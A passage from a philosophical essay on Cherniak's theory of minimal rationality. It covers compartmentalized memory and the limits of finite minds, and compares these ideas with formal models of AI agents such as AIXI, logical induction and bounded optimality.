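Intractability shows that people need shortcuts of some kind, but it does not follow that every shortcut is a good one. A particular habit might still be worse than another that takes no more computation. Cherniak recognizes that this is hard to judge, because one must know which problems will come up and how often, and this depends on people's goals and circumstances. He cites Richard Karp, a leading researcher on algorithms, who had met the same difficulty even with well-defined mathematical problems. So the argument shows that we cannot conclude people are irrational just because they make a particular error, but it does not show that they are rational.

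### Could finite minds master physics?

In the last chapter of *Minimal Rationality*, Cherniak applies the same ideas to science. Natural selection fitted human minds for hunting and gathering among middle-sized objects, and it would be an odd accident if they were also suited to the physics of galaxies and particles. The right theory might also be too unwieldy for any person to use, or even for a computer the size of the universe.

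Brown (1990), in *Cherniak on scientific realism*, discusses three arguments from the chapter that a finite agent cannot arrive at a true and complete theory of the universe. He concludes that none succeeds.

There are good reasons to share that verdict. Physicists have added writing, instruments and several centuries of mathematics to the minds of hunter-gatherers, and they have already learned a great deal about particles. As for unwieldiness, a theory can be short even when its consequences are too hard to derive. Newton's law of gravitation fits on one line, though working out how three bodies will move under it can be very hard. Cherniak himself insists that people believed the axioms of arithmetic without knowing whether Goldbach's conjecture followed from them. By the same reasoning, a physicist could believe the true laws of nature without being able to derive most of what they imply.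 The chapter gives grounds for caution about how much finite creatures will ever understand, but it does not prove that they will fail.

### A small working memory and a large store

Computation theory explains why people miss conclusions that are hard to reach, but not why they miss easy ones, so Cherniak turns to memory.

Cherniak takes a two-part model of memory from psychology. Short-term or working memory contains what a person is thinking about now. When Cherniak wrote, psychologists usually put its capacity at about six items, such as six randomly chosen words, and thought an item lasted less than half a minute unless the person repeated it. Later estimates are lower. In an influential 2001 review, Nelson Cowan put the limit at about four items when people cannot rehearse or group them. Long-term memory contains everything else a person knows and has no practical limit.

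On this model, people can combine beliefs or act on them only after recalling them to working memory. Beliefs that stay in long-term memory are more or less inactive. Some psychologists think more happens there, for example that people gradually fit a new memory into what they already know. Cherniak replies that even these theories allow far less reasoning in long-term memory than in working memory.

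The psychologist W. J. McGuire ran experiments on what he called the Socratic effect, in which merely asking people to state their beliefs on related matters makes those beliefs more consistent. The model explains this well, since the questions bring together beliefs that had been stored separately. Cherniak himself claims that the effect extends beyond humans. If stored beliefs don't interact, contradictions can be noticed and removed only in working memory. Any creature with this kind of memory must therefore be more rational about the beliefs it has in mind than about the rest, or its beliefs would gradually become chaotic.

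### The match and the mould

Cherniak's main example is a man who holds a lighted match near a petrol tank to see whether it is empty. The man knows that a flame can ignite petrol, and he uses matches to light bonfires. He also knows that his match has a flame, since he wouldn't touch the tip, and he doesn't want to die. Putting these beliefs together would take very little time.

Cherniak's explanation is that the man had filed the danger of flames under something like "ways of starting a fire" and the match in his hand under "ways of getting light". He needed light, so he searched only the second file.

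People often act on a belief one minute and overlook it the next. The simpler explanation is that they have the belief throughout and sometimes fail to recall it. A defender of ideal rationality could say that the man did not believe, at the fatal moment, that his match had a flame, but would then have to say that people keep losing beliefs and getting them back, with no explanation of the pattern.

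The same thing can happen to careful scientists. At least ten years before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds cause clear spots in cultures of bacteria, and that a clear spot means no bacteria are growing there. Yet they did not consider that the mould might be releasing something that stops bacteria from growing. Cherniak suggests that they had stored the fact about moulds as practical advice on contaminated dishes, and the fact about clear spots as part of microbiology.

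This explanation is plausible, but it was made after the fact. Nobody examined how these scientists had organized their knowledge, and some of them may have had the idea but not found it worth pursuing. The match example illustrates the model more securely, though it was constructed to fit it.

### Why memory needs compartments

It would be easy to treat these lapses as defects that a better-designed mind would not have. Cherniak argues that any mind with a small working memory and a large store would be prone to them:

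1. To act on its beliefs, an agent must recall the relevant ones at the right time, at least fairly often. If it recalled beliefs at random, its behaviour would have so little to do with them that it would not count as having beliefs.
2. The store is too large, and the time for acting too short, for the agent to search all of it. It must therefore search selectively.
3. A selective search does better than chance only if the agent stores related beliefs together. This is compartmentalization: beliefs in the same group tend to come to mind together, and beliefs in different groups seldom do.
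4. The agent will then often fail to notice that beliefs in different groups contradict each other, or that together they lead to a useful conclusion.

Cherniak sums up the result as "Global rationality requires some local irrationality." The man with the match comes to terrible harm because of a way of storing beliefs that usually serves people well.

The argument also offers an answer to David Hume, who marvelled at how readily the mind produces an idea just when it becomes useful, and called this "a kind of magical faculty in the soul". On Cherniak's account, this ability requires only a well-organized memory. How a memory should be organized depends partly on the agent. For example, someone who needs a conclusion that follows from two beliefs has a reason to store them together that someone who doesn't need it may lack.

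Compartments can also do harm. If there are too many small ones, beliefs are rarely considered together and the mind becomes fragmented. If there are a few large ones sealed off from each other, the mind begins to look like two people in one body. Herbert Simon had described a milder version of this in *Administrative Behavior*, where he wrote that human behaviour "exhibits a mosaic character". People act sensibly within each part of their lives, but the parts are only weakly connected.

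Psychology supports the facts this argument uses well. Working memory is small, people organize what they remember, and they often fail to recall things they know. The claim that an agent could not have beliefs without compartments is Cherniak's own inference, and the third step is its weakest point. A memory might compare a cue with every stored item at once, and then it would not need compartments. Cherniak allows that there might be other solutions, and that a creature with few enough beliefs could search them all.

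However, I doubt that this objection undermines the example of the man at the petrol tank. If he searches his memory for sources of light, he will recall the match and not the danger, even if the search covers his whole memory. Any memory that retrieves only a few beliefs at a time will leave some relevant ones behind. The conclusion that people will miss contradictions and useful inferences therefore seems safer than the claim about how memory must be arranged. As Cherniak points out, the argument also doesn't show that human memory is arranged in the best way. People might do better with different groupings.

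Keeping beliefs in separate compartments also stops an error in one compartment from spreading to the rest, which Cherniak compares to a quarantine. In standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so a person who held two contradictory beliefs and drew all their consequences would end up believing everything.

Compartments also explain how a modest author can reasonably believe that their own book contains a mistake. Anyone with a huge number of beliefs, stored in groups that seldom meet, almost certainly already holds some that contradict each other. The philosopher Keith Lehrer advised people not to accept that some of their beliefs are false, because doing so would guarantee inconsistency. Cherniak thinks they should accept it, since it is very probably true and their beliefs are almost certainly inconsistent anyway.

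## Idealized and bounded models of AI agents

AI researchers have built several formal models of rational agents, some with unlimited computing power and some with strict limits on it. Cherniak holds that the value of an idealization depends on its purpose, so he doesn't object to idealization as such. When he compares ideal rationality to phlogiston, he is objecting to idealizations that don't even roughly fit what they are supposed to describe.

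According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual defence of ideal agents is that physicists also begin with simple cases, leaving out friction, for example, and adding it later. The entry's objection is that physicists treat the simple model as a first step, whereas many philosophers treat their conclusions about ideal agents as final.

This suggests we can test whether an idealization is harmless by seeing if added detail brings it closer to the real thing. Physicists can correct the ideal gas law by adding a term for the size of the molecules, but they can't repair phlogiston theory this way because phlogiston doesn't exist. Unlimited reasoning power seems closer to phlogiston. An agent that can make every inference at once never has to choose which ones to make, but a finite agent always does, however fast it is. A theory of the unlimited agent therefore doesn't address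 one of the finite agent's main problems, though it might still be useful for some other purpose.

### AIXI

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) presents AIXI, a mathematical model of the best possible agent given unlimited computing power. At each step, the agent acts and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over its lifetime.

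AIXI does not know which environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a computer program could produce. It gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so a program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of the weight. Roughly, AIXI chooses the plan p with the highest value of

V(p) = Σ 2^(−length of q) × (total reward from following p in q)

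where the sum covers every program q that fits what the agent has seen so far.

AIXI is therefore limited, as humans are, by ignorance of the world, but its computation is unlimited. Hutter acknowledges that no computer could run it and offers a version called AIXItl, which considers only programs that are at most l bits long and run for at most t steps. Its computing time is on the order of t × 2ˡ, so it doubles with each added bit, just as Cherniak's truth tables double with each added proposition. Even if t were 1, Cherniak's imaginary computer, running since the Big Bang, could not yet have gone through all the programs of 136 bits, the length of seventeen characters of text.

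Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI is not even limit computable. Something is limit computable if a program can keep revising its answer until it settles on the right one, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. An agent that only has to come within a small margin of the best result is limit computable, but this puts no limit on how long a real machine would take to behave well.

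Hutter assumes unlimited computing power because he thinks the problem of AI lacks a clear definition. With enough power, perfect chess would be trivial, but it would still be unclear what counts as driving a car well or surviving in nature. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) therefore presents AIXI as more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm. Cherniak's objection applies to anyone who treats AIXI as a rough description of how real systems choose, but it doesn't refute AIXI as a definition, since a definition need not resemble any real agent.

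### Agents inside their environment

In Hutter's model, the agent and the environment are separate machines that exchange messages but cannot access each other's working memory. Real agents are part of the world they reason about. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, describes the problems this causes. An agent larger than its environment could hold an exact model of it and think through the consequences of every action. If it were unsure which environment it was in, it could model every possible one. An embedded agent cannot straightforwardly do any of this, because a complete model of the world would have to include a complete model of the agent.

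An agent cannot in general keep a full record of its memory inside one part of that memory, even though a description can be shorter than the thing it describes and programmers have written programs that print their own text. The agent therefore has to use a simplified picture of itself.

In Cherniak's finitary predicament, agents have too little time to draw all the consequences of their beliefs. An embedded agent also has too little room for all the beliefs it would need.

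More computing power does not remove every difficulty of this kind. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes the case where AIXI's environment contains a second AIXI. AIXI considers only environments whose behaviour a program can at least approximate in a certain way, and AIXI is too powerful to be part of such an environment. Proofs of good performance that assume the true environment is among those AIXI considers therefore no longer apply, and the first AIXI could be wrong about the second however long it thinks.

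Demski and Garrabrant mostly list open problems rather than present a finished model, so they have less to idealize. These problems include how an agent should reason when the real world is not among its hypotheses, and how it should combine models with different levels of detail. They do not set a minimum standard for rationality, and an agent could presumably have beliefs without solving any of these problems.

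### Logical induction

Another problem on the list is logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for this because it requires at least as much confidence in B as in A whenever A implies B. The person in Savage's example must therefore be as sure of the correct digit of π as of 1 + 1 = 2.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, offer a partial solution in the form of an algorithm that works like a stock market:

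1. Every mathematical statement has a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The price of the share is the reasoner's probability for the statement.
2. Each day, a slow theorem prover may announce new results, and simple programs called traders look for prices that don't fit together. If shares in "A" and "not A" cost 30 cents each, a trader can buy both for 60 cents and be sure of a dollar, without knowing what A means.
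3. The reasoner sets each day's prices so that a growing mixture of traders can make at most a tiny profit from them.

A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount. One consequence is that prices must eventually settle, because if a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high. A logical inductor also learns to give about a 10% chance to the claim that a distant digit of π is a 7, if the digits are hard to predict.

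Unlike AIXI, this algorithm can run on a computer, and its reasoner is not logically omniscient at any finite time. The remaining idealization is that its guarantees hold only in the limit or after some unknown delay. No program can compute how long each provable statement will take to become nearly certain. If one could, anyone could tell whether a statement was provable by waiting that long and checking its price, but Church's theorem and others like it rule this out.

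A reasoner could also meet the criterion while holding absurd beliefs for longer than a human lifetime. A logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days, because the change can't produce unlimited profits. The criterion therefore can't replace Cherniak's conditions, which concern what agents do while they still have time to act.

There is also no known way to make the algorithm concentrate on a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture. Garrabrant and colleagues list finding one as an open problem. Cherniak's minimal inference condition requires the ability to choose useful inferences, so an agent would need something besides a logical inductor to meet it.

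Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They expect that it can replace models in game theory and economics that assume logical omniscience. They also hope it will lead to practical methods, noting that the basic idea of Ray Solomonoff's uncomputable theory of prediction, on which AIXI draws, is common in practical machine learning. These uses are reasonable even though the model doesn't describe any real reasoner.

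### Bounded optimality

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian include the machine's limits in their standard of rationality. They criticize AI researchers for designing programs that would eventually find the right action, such as a chess program that might choose the right move but take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

An agent is bounded-optimal if its program does as well as any program could on the same machine in the same environments. In symbols, the best program is

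l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), for l in L_M

Here M is the machine, L_M is the set of programs it can run, and E is a set of environments, each with a probability. V(l, M, E) is the average score of program l, and "argmax" means the program with the highest average score.

In an example from Russell and Subramanian, an agent has three rules for making a decision. The quick rule takes 2 seconds and earns 0.2 on average, the middle rule takes 5 seconds and earns 0.5, and the slow rule takes 7 seconds and earns 0.7. A deadline arrives at a random moment in the first 10 seconds, and the agent then acts on the best rule it has finished. If it runs all three in order, it has a 50% chance of finishing only the quick rule and a 30% chance of finishing both the quick and middle rules. It never finishes the slow one. Its average score is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

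The same calculation gives the scores of other programs, and shows what would change on a machine twice as fast:

| Program | Original machine | Machine twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Quick rule only | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Middle rule only | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Slow rule only | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| All three in order | 0.25 | 0.435 |

The most accurate rule is a poor choice on the original machine because it too often fails to finish, but on the faster machine no program does better than running that rule alone.

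Running several rules can help in more realistic cases. Russell and Subramanian simulated a machine that reads postcodes and must finish with each letter before the next one arrives. At the best speed, about six letters a minute, a well-chosen sequence of neural networks did about 7% better than the best single network and needed no extra computing power.

The remaining idealization is that the designer must know how likely each environment is and how to score the results. Finding the best program can also be extremely hard. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of about 2 to the power of 67 million programs, and Russell and Subramanian say they can't yet name the best one for chess. But the agent doesn't have to do this search. As in Thorstad's account, it can meet the standard without having worked out that it does.

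Bounded optimality passes the test for idealizations better than AIXI or logical induction because its standard depends on the machine. It is meant to give AI designers a target they can reach, and Russell and Subramanian prove that it is reachable in simple cases.

Bounded optimality still answers a different question from Cherniak's, which is how rational an agent must be to have beliefs. Russell and Subramanian judge an agent by what it does and leave open whether it thinks at all. Their mail sorter could be bounded-optimal without having any beliefs, while the man who holds a match to the petrol tank has plenty of beliefs even though he is far from bounded-optimal.

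### A program for a whole mind

In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, Cherniak considered how limits apply to AI itself. Many researchers hoped to explain the mind by finding the program it runs. He asked how big such a program would be and whether anyone could check that it was right.

He estimated the size by adding up what a person has to store:

| Part | Basis of the estimate | Elements |
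|---|---|---|
| Words and concepts | A college dictionary for words, and another for concepts | 100,000 |
| General knowledge | As many entries as both dictionaries | 100,000 |
| Memories of events | One a minute for 70 years, less a third for sleep and nine tenths of the rest forgotten | 2,000,000 |
| Goals | About as many as items of general knowledge | 100,000 |
| Visual patterns | A reader of Chinese who plays chess and recognizes faces and places | 200,000 |
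| Other senses | As many as for vision | 200,000 |
| Movements | As many as for vision | 200,000 |

The total is about 3 million, and Cherniak gives a range of 1 to 10 million. As a check, he calculated whether 10 million elements would fit in a brain. If a fifth of the cortex's synapses were available for storage, each element would have about a million synapses, enough to record some sixty pages of text.

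These numbers are guesses, and the largest depends on how much people forget. If they forgot 99% of events instead of 90%, the total would fall to a little over 1 million, which is still within Cherniak's range. The elements also vary greatly in size, so the count is only a rough guide to the length of the program.

A program is hard to check because one step can lead to many others, and the number of possible paths grows too fast for anyone to try them all. A computer disk can hold more symbols than a program but is easier to check, because its parts are largely independent and a manufacturer can test a sample of them. The parts of a mind, like those of a program, are closely connected, so an error in one belief can affect many others, though compartments limit the spread. Cherniak also expected a program of the mind to be a "kludge", a patchwork of inelegant special-purpose methods.

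Mathematical proof offers little help. When Cherniak wrote, the computer scientist David Parnas had seen such proofs only for programs of well under 500 lines, and a proof for a huge program would itself be too long to trust. A proof could also show at most that the mind's quick methods are right often enough, and "often enough" is as hard to define for a program as it is for human shortcuts.

Cherniak concluded that people might have the correct program for the mind but be unable to verify that it was correct. He left open whether a simpler program, built differently from a human mind, could produce the full range of intelligent behaviour.

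Cherniak's argument is strong against complete verification, but much weaker against relying on a system. Passengers judge taxi drivers by their record and licence, though nobody has verified the drivers' minds. Cherniak himself says that engineers accept bridges and calculators on imperfect evidence. He doubts that people could rely on an intelligent program as they do on a taxi driver, but whether they could depends on how well the tests represent later use. He also accepts that smaller parts of a mind's program should be easier to manage if engineers can separate them cleanly.

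Some of what Cherniak wrote applies well to later AI. He thought that neural networks, which learn from examples and spread what they learn over many connections, could only make evaluation harder. In a footnote, he described a trend in AI of growing practical success with "diminishing understanding of how and where the software works".

### Compartments and feasibility in language models

Cherniak's account of memory suggests one way to think about the mistakes language models make. The text a model is processing is a little like working memory, and what it learned in training is a little like long-term memory. If the comparison holds, a model that learned two facts from separate documents should sometimes fail to combine them but succeed when both appear in the question.

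That pattern could have other causes. The model might have learned one of the facts only in a particular wording, so an experimenter would first have to check that it could state each fact in several ways. Or it might retrieve both facts but run out of computation steps before combining them. Contradictions between separate conversations would be even weaker evidence, because many systems generate words partly at random and can give two different answers to the same question without any compartments. The comparison with human memory is loose, because in many models all the stored numbers contribute to every word, whereas a belief that a person fails to recall may contribute nothing.

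Cherniak's feasibility ordering fits recent events more directly. AI systems proved VP ≠ VNP after mathematicians had failed for decades, so an inference that is beyond one agent can be feasible for another, as Cherniak's account leads one to expect. These systems are still finite. They produced each proof with a limited amount of computing, and Church's theorem applies to any computer that runs them.

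If a system could prove hard theorems but failed at tasks that people find easy, Cherniak could describe it as having an unusual feasibility ordering. Evnine would accept this only up to a point, since he argues that no rational creature could be unable to make the most basic inferences. An observer would also have to rule out simpler explanations, such as that the system misread the question or lacked relevant examples in training.

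### Cherniak's readers in AI

Some AI researchers read Cherniak. Russell and Subramanian say in their history of the subject that minimal rationality sets lower rather than upper bounds on a rational agent's reasoning powers. Doyle (1992), in *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, cites the book in passing as an example of work outside AI on the limits of rationality.

Doyle's argument has more in common with Cherniak's than this brief citation suggests. He complains that the only advice a reasoner seems to get from logic is "If it's sound, do it!", which would lead to many worthless inferences. Cherniak made the same point with the example of a person who derives only "p and p" from p. Drawing on economics, Doyle wants AI systems to weigh the value of an inference against the resources it uses, but he prefers methods that make good choices without calculating this each time. For example,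 a traveller may do well simply by copying a better-informed companion with similar tastes.

Aaronson (2011) also mentions Cherniak's work in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, which treats logical omniscience as one of the problems that complexity theory can help clarify. Cherniak's influence is harder to find in work on AI safety. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote *Logical Induction* at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The paper's long reference list includes Hintikka, Savage and Simon, but not Cherniak.
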